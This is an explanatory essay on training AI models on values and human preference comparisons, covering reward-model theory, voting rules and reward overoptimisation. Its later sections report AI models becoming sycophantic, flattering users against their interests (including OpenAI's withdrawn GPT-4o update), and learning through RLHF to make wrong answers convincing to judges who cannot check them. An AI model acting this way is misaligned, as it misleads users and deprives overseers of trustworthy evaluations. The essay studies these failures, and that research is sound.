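The two principles rank the replies in opposite orders. If honesty gets two thirds of the votes, the loss is lowest when A, B and C get evenly spaced rewards, with A highest. Their values of *x* are also evenly spaced, so among rewards that are weighted sums of *x* and *y*, the best is a multiple of *x* alone.

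We now add a near-copy of each reply, with *x* lower by 0.01 and *y* higher by 0.02. Each copy is 0.01 better than its original on both honesty and gentleness. But even after training on the new comparisons, the reward still depends mostly on *x*, so each copy gets a lower reward than its original.

Hollender and Kraiczy explain this with the idea of a budget. When principles disagree about an answer, training penalises a large reward difference in either direction, which limits how far apart the rewards can be. Comparisons that occur often, or that are between very different answers, have the most influence on how training uses this budget, and a small improvement that every principle favours may get none of it.

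Even a difference of 0.01 could do harm, because an assistant trained to raise this reward could keep adding statistics and muddying the explanation. Each change would raise the reward while making the reply worse on both principles.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can also fail for more flexible reward functions, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width. They conjecture that it can fail for the larger networks that developers use. Their proofs rely on carefully placed answers, so they show that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

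They also prove that training simple rewards like the one above does satisfy Pareto optimality if the compared answers differ in every possible direction equally often, and always by the same distance. Covering every direction equally often is not enough if the distances vary. Developers could make the distances equal by rescaling each comparison, but covering all directions equally often is harder and may require new data.

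### Training towards one value changes others

Even a perfect ranking of answers would not confine training to the values it was meant to teach. To measure how much training towards one value affects others, Liu and colleagues distilled 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They trained four openly available models towards one value at a time, using preference comparisons for 49 of the values and example answers for all 66. Then they tested each trained model on over 11,000 scenarios in which two of the values conflicted. If the model's average score on some value was *a* before training and *a*′ afterwards, the effect was

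(*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) for a rise, and (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* for a fall.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 is an effect of 0.5, because it closes half the gap to 1. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 is an effect of −0.5.

In one set of runs, with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons, the average effect was 0.33 on the intended value and 0.18, in either direction, on the other values. The largest fall was 0.79. Some of this spillover comes from the design, since a model that favours one value in a conflict has to give less weight to another. But the pattern was similar across models and training methods, with an average correlation of 0.76, so it is unlikely to be noise.

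A writer could not have predicted from the descriptions of two values how training a model on one would affect the other. The similarity between the descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with that effect. Liu and colleagues made better predictions using the model's internal activity. They recorded this activity while the model gave answers that supported a value and answers that opposed it, and took the difference as the model's representation of that value. The similarity between these representations had a correlation of up to 0.45 with the effects. The highest correlation a predictor of this kind could have reached was 0.89.

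They also cite Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ruth asked for both honesty and gentleness. Training a model to be gentle might make it less honest, and a developer couldn't tell that from her sentence.

Models also keep to some sets of values more reliably than others. Liu and colleagues trained models on 64 sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated one of the values into the conversation, as if the model had written it. Models kept to their values more reliably when the six had similar internal representations (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the written descriptions made no detectable difference. Developers who use a real constitution train many values at once into much larger models, so these effects may differ in size there.

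### Discretion or background knowledge

He et al. note that lawmakers often leave words open on purpose, so that people who disagree can support the same law and courts can apply it to circumstances nobody foresaw. A written description of values also needs room for interpretation, to cover what its writer left out.

In one case Zhang and colleagues describe, it helped that OpenAI's Model Spec left room for interpretation. A user in a dangerous area wanted instructions for building a weapon for self-defence. All five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but some also suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges found every answer compliant, and the Model Spec did not settle which kind was better, but the answers with suggestions were more useful.

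But models differ in the common sense they use to fill the gaps. In the conflict scenarios, the top priority tended to be ethical responsibility for Claude models, emotional depth for Google's Gemini, and efficiency for the models from OpenAI and xAI. If these tendencies carry over to Ruth's case, the reply to her sentence will depend partly on which company's assistant she uses.

Courts also have discretion, but they give reasons, follow precedents, and answer to higher courts. He and his colleagues find few such checks in the training of AI models. If a judge model took "harm" to include bad news, Ruth would have no ruling to read and nobody to appeal to. She could object to a particular reply, but that interpretation would already have shaped the assistant.

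A longer document would settle some of these cases, but parts of it would have to be about judgment itself. When Liu and colleagues screened the 211 tenets for concrete traits they could train and test, their instructions were to exclude any tenet like "weighs the magnitude of different priorities proportionally when appropriate". Such a tenet is sensible advice, but a model needs good judgment to follow it.

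Whether it helps to give the model latitude therefore depends on what the description leaves out. Nearly every reader would add the missing exception to "keep your promises" for the man who passes a car crash, so a model that adds it is using knowledge the writer took for granted. But if a model settles how to weigh Ruth's honesty against her fear, it is making her decision for her, because reasonable readers would disagree about the answer.

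Disagreement among models is a rough way to tell the two apart. It misses errors that the models share, such as a tendency to read rules too broadly. But a developer could easily check for it by showing several models Ruth's sentence and asking whether the assistant should open with the survival rate. If the models disagreed, the assistant could ask Ruth.

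## How are values inferred from choices between two options?

A reward model is trained on Ruth's choices between replies, and it then scores millions of others she will never see. The usual training method comes from work on simulated robots and video games.

### From video clips to a trained system

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train systems on tasks that people can recognise when done well but can't easily define or demonstrate. One task was a backflip by a simulated robot. A person watched pairs of video clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to pick the better clip in a pair. A reward model learned to predict these choices by scoring what happened in each clip. A standard training algorithm then adjusted the robot's behaviour to raise the score, and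 the new behaviour supplied more clips to compare. The robot learned the backflip with about an hour of human time.

The researchers asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some tasks, and they were just as useful for learning. They also kept collecting comparisons during training, which stopped the robot from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model because people saw the odd behaviour and chose the other option.

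Developers of language models follow much the same steps, with replies in place of clips. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain, they also penalise the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. If this training worked perfectly, the new probability of each reply would be proportional to

(old probability) × e^(β*r*)

where *r* is the reply's score and β is how hard the training pushes. Suppose two replies start out equally likely and one scores 0.2 higher. With β at 1, the model gives the higher-scoring reply 55% of the time. With β at 20, it does so 98% of the time. A small error in the scores can therefore settle almost every answer.

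### Reading scores from choice rates

To fit a reward model, developers have to assume something about how scores lead to choices. Most of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the chance that someone picks A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

The chance that people pick A depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's score is 1 higher and 88% when it is 2 higher. A developer can therefore calculate the difference from people's choices. If people pick A a fraction *p* of the time, the difference is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so a choice rate of 73% gives ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1.0. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the loss in the previous section.

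Chess ratings work the same way. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win, even if they have never met. The formula is similarly useful for predicting choices between options that nobody has compared. If people pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each gap is about 1, so the gap between A and C is about 2, and the formula predicts that people will pick A over C 88% of the time.

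Adding 100 to every score changes none of these predictions. Christiano and colleagues shifted their scores to average zero, but any other average would have worked as well. No score therefore marks the line between good and bad. If every reply Ruth saw was cruel, the least cruel would still score highest, and her choices wouldn't show that she'd have preferred no reply at all.

Under the formula, more consistent choices also imply stronger feelings. Suppose Ruth picks large type over small type 99 times in 100 because it is slightly easier to read. She wavers over whether to open with the survival rate, and chooses to do so 60% of the time. The gaps are 4.6 and 0.4, so type size counts eleven times as much as the survival rate, even though the survival rate is the question that keeps her awake. The inference makes sense when someone is judging which of two stones is heavier, because a bigger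 difference is easier to feel. But it fails when a choice is hard because much is at stake on both sides.

The estimated gap also depends on how often people are assumed to answer at random. If they do so 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a 73% choice rate implies a gap of 1.13 instead of 1.0. A 95% rate implies an infinite gap instead of 2.9, because random answers alone would account for the other 5%.

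### A slight majority against a strong minority

Developers usually pool choices from many people. As before, reply A opens with the survival rate, while reply B asks first. Suppose 60% of patients slightly prefer A, which saves them a question and leaves them 1 point better off than B would. The other 40% dread the number, and A leaves them 5 points worse off. If everyone picks the reply they prefer, A wins 60% of the choices and gets a score 0.4 higher than B's. Yet the average effect of giving A instead of B is

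0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

so patients as a whole would do better with B.

No formula could recover this from the choices. If the minority lost only half a point, they would still pick B, and the record would show the same 60–40 split, but the average would favour A by 0.4. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always rank options by average utility. The cause is what they call hidden context, meaning anything that influences people's choices but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Here, that is whether the patient dreads the number. In their example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users are too well off to care about grants for low-income students. It learns not to mention the grants, which slightly helps the majority and badly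 hurts the students who need them.

The 60–40 example assumes that people choose consistently even when they hardly care. Suppose instead that each patient wavered as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, with the points as scores. The 60% who prefer A would then pick it only 73% of the time, and the other 40% would almost never pick it. A would win 44% of all choices, so B would rightly come first. How much people waver can therefore indicate how strongly they feel, but a developer who sees only the pooled choices can't tell whether it does. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that hidden context does little harm when it acts as random noise that affects every option alike.

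Average utility isn't always the right target either. It requires comparing one person's utility with another's, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. For example, a few parents who can't bear any mention of evolution could decide what everyone's children learn in biology.

### Choices as votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that when people disagree, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule, provided it has unlimited data and can give each option any score. An option's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to another option drawn at random.

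Halpern and colleagues set out the proof. At the best fit, each reply's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, since otherwise changing its score slightly would improve the fit. A reply with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so the reply with the higher actual win rate must have the higher score.

One weakness of the Borda count is that adding a near-copy of one reply can change the order of the existing replies. Suppose the same patients are also offered B′, a clumsily worded copy of B that they all find slightly worse. The table gives the percentage of patients who prefer each reply to each of the others.

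| Reply | Over A | Over B | Over B′ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 70 |
| B′ | 40 | 0 | – | 20 |

B now comes first because it beat a worse version of itself, even though no patient has changed their mind about A and B.

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences into one decision. It tests voting rules against axioms, which are properties a good rule should have. The result in this example breaks two of them. One axiom requires that an option that beats every other option head to head, as A does here, should win. The other requires that adding a near-copy of an option should not change the result. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce near-copies all the time, because they express the same answer in many slightly different ways. Here the copy happened to help the reply that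 is better on average, but a clumsy copy of A would have helped A.

The Borda count respects unanimity. If everyone prefers one reply to another, the preferred reply has the higher win rate. So the reversed rankings in the previous section can't occur when each reply can have its own score. The problem with copies remains because the voting rule causes it.

Even cleaning the data can change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace divided votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the model. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins two, B wins one and B′ wins none, so A is first again.

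Raters who understood the system could also manipulate it. Suppose the 60% who want A falsely claim to prefer the clumsy B′ to B. B's average drops to 40, B′ rises to 50, and A wins with 60. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters have this incentive to misreport, but they don't document anyone doing so.

The researchers did find signs of hidden context in real data. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful reply in some pairs and the less harmful reply in others. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52% of cases. The model trained on harmlessness did so in 4% of cases, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance. The model trained on both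 did so in 25% of cases.

As a remedy, they had the reward model estimate a range of scores for each reply instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed or applied different standards. Ranking replies by the bottom of the range cut the jailbreak figure to 13% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This helps a cautious developer avoid replies that some people find terrible, but it doesn't reveal the true average, because the ranges come from the same comparisons.

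Public rankings of AI models have the same problem, since many pool users' votes into one score per model. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* argues that such a score can mislead when some users want caution and others want creativity.

### Summed reward and regret

Training a reward model only on Ruth's choices would prevent other patients' choices from outweighing hers, but the model would still depend on assumptions about how a person chooses.

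Christiano and colleagues scored each video clip by adding up the rewards for its moments. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people instead judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible.

Suppose a delivery robot loses one point for every step it takes until it reaches a door five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips add up to −2, so the summed-reward formula predicts that people will pick each one half the time. Almost anyone would pick the first. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

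(best total from its start) − (reward during the clip + best total from its end)

The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second. If regret replaces summed reward in the formula, the predicted chance that people pick the first clip is 98%.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people choose by regret but developers assume they choose by summed reward. The developers learn how much worse each step is than the best step available, and they mistake that for the reward. In the example, a step towards the door gets 0 and a step away gets −2, though the true reward for each is −1. If someone locked the door and opened another at the opposite end of the corridor, a robot using the true reward would go to the new door, but a robot using the mistaken reward would still go to the old one.

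In the 2022 paper, people compared clips, and regret predicted their choices better than summed reward did. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* accepts this result but notes that summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler and much research builds on it. It adds that the main method of training language models on human feedback follows from either assumption. The difference probably matters most for an AI that carries out long tasks. But Ruth, too, may pick the reply that asks first because of where it leads, since she can still request the number later but can't forget it once she has heard it.

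### Single cases and whole rules

Ruth might accept any one grim statistic and still not want every conversation to turn to death. That preference concerns the assistant's behaviour as a whole, so no single pair of replies reveals it. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study people who hold several priorities at once, some of them about how an entire decision rule should behave. They prove that comparisons of single cases can miss such priorities completely.

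In a version of their main example, a charity's program has two food parcels to assign, and the candidates are Miriam's cousin and a stranger. Miriam mainly wants nobody to go without (a weight of 0.9), but she also slightly favours family (0.1). The program asks her who should get the first parcel, without mentioning the second. Equality favours the cousin if the stranger is getting the second parcel, and the stranger if the cousin is getting it. These cases cancel out, so Miriam picks her cousin because of her slight preference for family. The same thing happens when the program asks about the second parcel, so it concludes that both should go to her cousin. By Miriam's own weights, that outcome is worth 0.1, while one parcel each would be worth 0.95 (0.9 for equality plus 0.05 for the one parcel her cousin gets).

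Asking her more questions of this kind wouldn't help. When a priority cancels out exactly, Miriam's answers are consistent with any weight below 1 on that priority. The proof assumes that she considers every possible use of the other parcel equally, whereas a real person might picture just one. But if Miriam pictured the stranger already holding a parcel, she would choose her cousin for the sake of equality, and the program would still count that choice as favouritism.

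Priorities that don't cancel out can also mislead the program. Suppose Miriam thinks her cousin should get 55% of the food and the stranger 45%, and she measures unfairness by adding up the squared gaps between these shares and the actual ones. If the stranger has the second parcel, giving her cousin the first reduces unfairness by 0.60. If her cousin has the second, giving the stranger the first reduces it by only 0.40. Because the first reduction is larger, she names her cousin both times. The program fits her answers perfectly but gives the cousin everything, which is far from the split she wants.

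Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities in words, then using comparisons to find how much weight they give each one. The descriptions and choices would each supply information the other leaves out. Flanigan and Si have sketched the method but not yet tested it, and it can't recover the weight of a priority that cancels out exactly unless researchers also ask other kinds of questions.

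### Conflict and indifference

A question may have no answer even if it brings out all of someone's priorities. Flanigan and Si contrast two choices about what a runaway trolley will hit. The first is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, and nothing the person cares about favours either one. The second is between her mother and 1,000 strangers, and she has powerful reasons on both sides. The Bradley–Terry model represents both cases as a gap near zero between the two options' scores.

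Their model distinguishes indifference from conflict by adding up the evidence for each option separately, giving totals *s*⁺ and *s*⁻. A person is indifferent when *s*⁺ + *s*⁻ is small, and conflicted when the sum is large but the difference between the totals is small in comparison. If honesty gives Ruth 0.50 in favour of hearing the number and fear gives her 0.45 against, the sum is 0.95 and the difference is only 0.05, so she is conflicted. Flanigan and Si prove that the Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which people are never indifferent or conflicted and every priority applies to one case at a time.

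People do seem to feel such conflict. The researchers examined interviews in which 20 people thought aloud about which of two patients should get a kidney, and 18 of them hedged, went back and forth or otherwise showed indecision at least once in three comparisons. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The formula would treat that person's choice the same way as a preference for large type.

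To test the effect of making people choose when they are undecided, Flanigan and Si simulated people who weighed five features of each candidate. When undecided, some flipped a coin, some followed their most important priority, and some picked the candidate most like themselves. The weights the program learned from these choices were off by 14 to 24% of the largest possible error. Its decisions were still good on average, losing at most 2.6% of the value at stake. But in the worst single decision, it lost between 17 and 39% of the largest amount that any decision could put at stake, which a developer who checked only the average would miss.

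Letting people say that they were undecided helped a lot. In one setting, the program learned the weights to within 0.05 after about 25 questions, where the largest possible error is 2. With forced answers, it was still off by 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated people answered exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Throwing out the undecided answers led to a larger error of 0.34. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues similarly left out pairs of clips that people marked as impossible to compare.

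An undecided answer helps narrow down the weights because it shows that two sets of reasons are nearly balanced. The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, but real people might click "undecided" to save effort. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that this could shrink the benefit.

### Weighted sums and rules of thumb

Researchers who model one person's moral choices often assume that the person weights the features of each option and adds them up. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, argue that people often do something simpler. In interviews about kidney patients, some people cared whether a patient had any dependents but ignored how many. Others just counted the features in each patient's favour.

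These shortcuts can lead to different choices than a weighted sum would. Suppose one patient would gain 10 years of life, has a child and has waited three years. Another would gain 20 years, has no children and has waited two. Someone who counts the features favoring each patient picks the first, two to one, and would do so even if the second stood to gain 40 years. With a weighted sum, enough extra years would switch the choice to the second patient. Similarly, if someone cares only whether a patient has any dependents, a weighted sum fitted to her choices between patients with none and one will wrongly predict that she cares even more about the difference between one and four.

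The models that Cousins and colleagues propose work in two steps. First, they learn a rule for each feature of the options. The rule may ignore the feature, apply a threshold to it or let its effect level off, and it can also depend on another feature. The models then combine the results, either by counting or with the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers report that their models predicted people's choices in kidney decisions at least as well as earlier models did.

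A large neural network could also learn the threshold, but nobody could see it in the network. The main advantage of the two-step models is that people can read the rules and object to them. This matters to some of the people whose choices the models describe, including one interview participant who worried that AI systems "don't think like a human". But a model that reproduces people's choices faithfully copies their shortcuts along with their values. Someone who counts features because she is tired may not want a hospital to do the same. The model can only show the rule, so she has to decide whether the hospital should use it.

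### Optimising against an imperfect score

Every reward model will contain some errors, from the assumptions above or from too little data. A search for high scores then tends to find the replies that the model overrates, like the promise in the first section that Ruth would recover. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to label pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the labels. They then optimised against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

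At first both scores rose. Then the proxy's score kept climbing while the gold score fell.

One way to optimise is to generate *n* replies and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new pattern of replies has moved from the original. For this method the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

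*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β depend on the proxy (this β is not the one in the training formula). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 replies. At *d* = 4, or about 24 million replies, the whole gain is gone. The researchers chose this formula using tests with up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

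Random error alone would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of the same width. Choosing replies with high proxy scores then selects partly for luck, so only half of the apparent gain is real, but the real gain keeps growing. For the gold score to fall, the noise must have a different distribution, or the proxy must be wrong in a more systematic way about the replies that the search finds.

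More data and larger proxies helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A penalty for moving too far from the original model worked no better than stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. Some newer methods leave out the reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too, using GPT-4 in place of human judges. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not eliminate the over-optimisation.

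The newest evidence puts a price on better data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log *M*, *K*))

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The formula fitted their results closely, with R² between 97 and 99%. It implies that going from a thousand comparisons to a million, with *K* large enough not to matter, raises the gain by only about 41%, because the logarithm doubles and √2 is about 1.41. It also gives developers a rule for when to stop: *K* should grow with log *M*. Allowing less wastes data, and allowing more risks over-optimisation.

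The logarithm comes from assuming that each reply's true quality is a random draw from a bell curve. A set of *M* comparisons covers at most 2*M* replies, and the best of that many draws improves very slowly as *M* increases. Real replies resemble one another, so a reward model can learn about replies that nobody compared. This makes the close fit more surprising than the theory suggests.

In the experiments by Gao and by Aouad and their colleagues, the gold model is correct by definition. The falling curves therefore measure how far a proxy diverges from the gold model, but not the gold model's own errors. If people tend to favour long replies and the gold model has learned this from them, the experiments treat length as quality and count a proxy that rewards it as accurate.

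## What systematic errors do people make when they compare answers?

### Length and polish

People comparing answers in a hurry may pick the longer, more formatted one, because length and layout are visible at a glance and suggest effort. For example, two replies might both tell someone that the hospital café is closed on Sundays, but one adds a bold heading, an apology and a paragraph on eating well during treatment. A hurried reader may choose that one. A reward model fitted to such choices learns to give long replies higher scores.

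A developer can try to estimate this bias and subtract it. Suppose people pick the longer of two replies 60% of the time when the content is equally good. By the Bradley–Terry formula, length adds ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, to the gap between the replies' scores. If a particular long reply beats a short one 65% of the time, the gap is 0.62. Subtracting 0.41 leaves 0.21, so on content alone the long reply would win about 55% of the time. But this correction treats extra words as worthless in every reply, as they are in the café reply, when the extra words in a reply about a scan result may be the part Ruth needs.

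Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 misconceptions and tested a reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each misconception, the model scored a wrong reply that convincingly agreed with the user, a bare correction, and a correction that explained the mistake. The wrong reply outscored the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than the explained correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time. Both corrections were true, so the difference between their scores came from the fuller wording. An explanation does help someone with a false belief, so part of that difference was deserved, but the scores don't show how much.

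A confident tone can have a similar effect, since readers who can't check a claim may judge it by how sure it sounds. But people don't always prefer confident answers. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice and found that the preferred ones used more indirect language. A person may want a firm answer about a train time but a tentative one about a marriage, so a developer who subtracted a fixed amount from the score of every confident answer would get one of those cases wrong.

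### Agreeing with the person who asks

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user when it should disagree. People can reward it even when they aren't vain. If a patient wrongly believes that her treatment ends in May, a reply that assumes May will look accurate to her, and one that correctly says July will look like a mistake.

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public dataset on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive. They used these labels to predict which reply people chose, and were right for 71.3% of new pairs. Any one feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, although people also tended to choose more truthful replies, other things being equal.

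That analysis counted agreement with users who were right together with agreement with users who were wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to rate each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched the majority judgment of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies and how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

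| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in each of the first two datasets and 52% in the third. This preference is mild, and much of it is harmless. On valid factual claims, where agreeing is correct, the gap was about 14 points in the first two datasets.

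The averages hide a much larger bias in one case, however. When users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, the gap in favor of the more agreeable reply was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena. It was 3.4 in Anthropic's dataset and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users of an open website. Anthropic's crowdworkers only played the part of the user, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a study of diverse values. So the bias may be strongest when the judge is also the person the reply flatters. But the datasets also differ in other ways, including their topics, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

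Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative judges and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreeing with users who need correcting, but they haven't tested either remedy. Rebalancing seems worth trying, because a model trained mostly on examples where the user is right can learn to favor agreement even if every choice in the data was sound.

People can prefer an AI that takes their side even when it makes them less willing to repair a relationship. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with an AI over eight rounds. Half used a model that endorsed their behaviour about as often as commercial models did, and the rest used one that rarely endorsed it. Those who used the sycophantic model were 25% more convinced that they were in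 the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. A second experiment, in which 804 people read about an invented conflict, found the same pattern, with larger effects on conviction and willingness to repair.

Those ratings are partly accurate, because someone may want support after a quarrel and a supportive reply gives it. But a developer who treats them as a measure of how good the advice is will train the model to give advice that leaves friends estranged.

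### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included, among other changes, a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

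Before the launch, OpenAI let a small number of users try the update, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' vague unease against good numbers, and it launched the update based on the numbers. It has since said that it will test for sycophancy before launches and let qualitative concerns block a release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

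This is the company's own early account, and it can't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed because several things changed at once. It does show a weakness in the trial, which measured whether users liked the replies. The new reward had trained the model to achieve nearly the same thing, so replies that reflect an error in the reward will tend to score well in a trial of this kind.

### From a slight bias to a strong one

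A bias of a few points in people's choices needn't stay small. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how much training can enlarge it. Suppose a share *p* of the original model's replies to some false belief agree with it, and the rest correct it. Under ideal training, the share of agreeing replies changes by

*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

where *m*₁ is the average of e^(β*r*) over the agreeing replies, *m*₀ is the same average over the correcting ones, and *Z* is the average over all of them. As before, *r* is the reward and β is how hard the training pushes.

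Sycophancy therefore rises whenever *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀, which can happen even if corrections score higher on average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 10% are so charming that they score 3. The average agreeing reply then scores 0.3. If half the original replies agree, training with β at 0.5 lowers that share to 45%, but training with β at 2 raises it to 85%, because e^(β*r*) then gives the few charming replies far more weight. A developer who first trained with β at 0.5 would see sycophancy fall and might conclude that the reward was safe.

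If a model rarely agrees with the false belief before training, the factor *p*(1 − *p*) is small, so training increases agreement less. For example, if 1% of its original replies agree, the same training with β = 2 raises the share to about 5%.

Shapira and colleagues propose that when a reply agrees with a false belief, developers subtract a penalty from its reward that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. Developers would still need a way to recognise false beliefs, and a model that was sycophantic before this stage of training could remain so, because the penalty is designed only to prevent an increase.

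Many models may already be sycophantic before they are trained on preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three families of open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training, which gave nine comparisons. After learning from example answers, but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

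This is good evidence that human comparisons don't cause most of the sycophancy in these models. But the models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may differ. Example answers can also come from existing models, as OpenAI says of its own training, so some of the sycophancy in those answers could come from earlier preference training. Whatever causes the models' sycophancy, a specification built from Ruth's choices will still contain any bias in those choices.

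A good record of a person's values could even make a model more likely to agree with that person when it shouldn't. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, such inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

### Wrong answers that people cannot check

In another part of the 2023 study, crowdworkers without internet access compared the wrong but convincing replies with the explained corrections. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so the wrong replies didn't flatter them. They usually chose the corrections, but less reliably when the misconceptions were harder.

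Training can exploit judges' failure to detect some errors. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right, 30 are obviously wrong and 20 are wrong in ways the judges can't detect. The judges approve 70. Training could raise that to 100 by correcting the 30 obvious errors or by making them undetectable. The judges' approval is the same in both cases, so the reward doesn't favor correcting the errors.

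*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that standard training with human feedback made models better at convincing people their answers were correct, but no better at the tasks. People had between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. After the training, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about a text and by 18.3% on programming problems. Those models are old now, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models mislead people, but the same thing can happen with any model when the judge can't find some of the errors.

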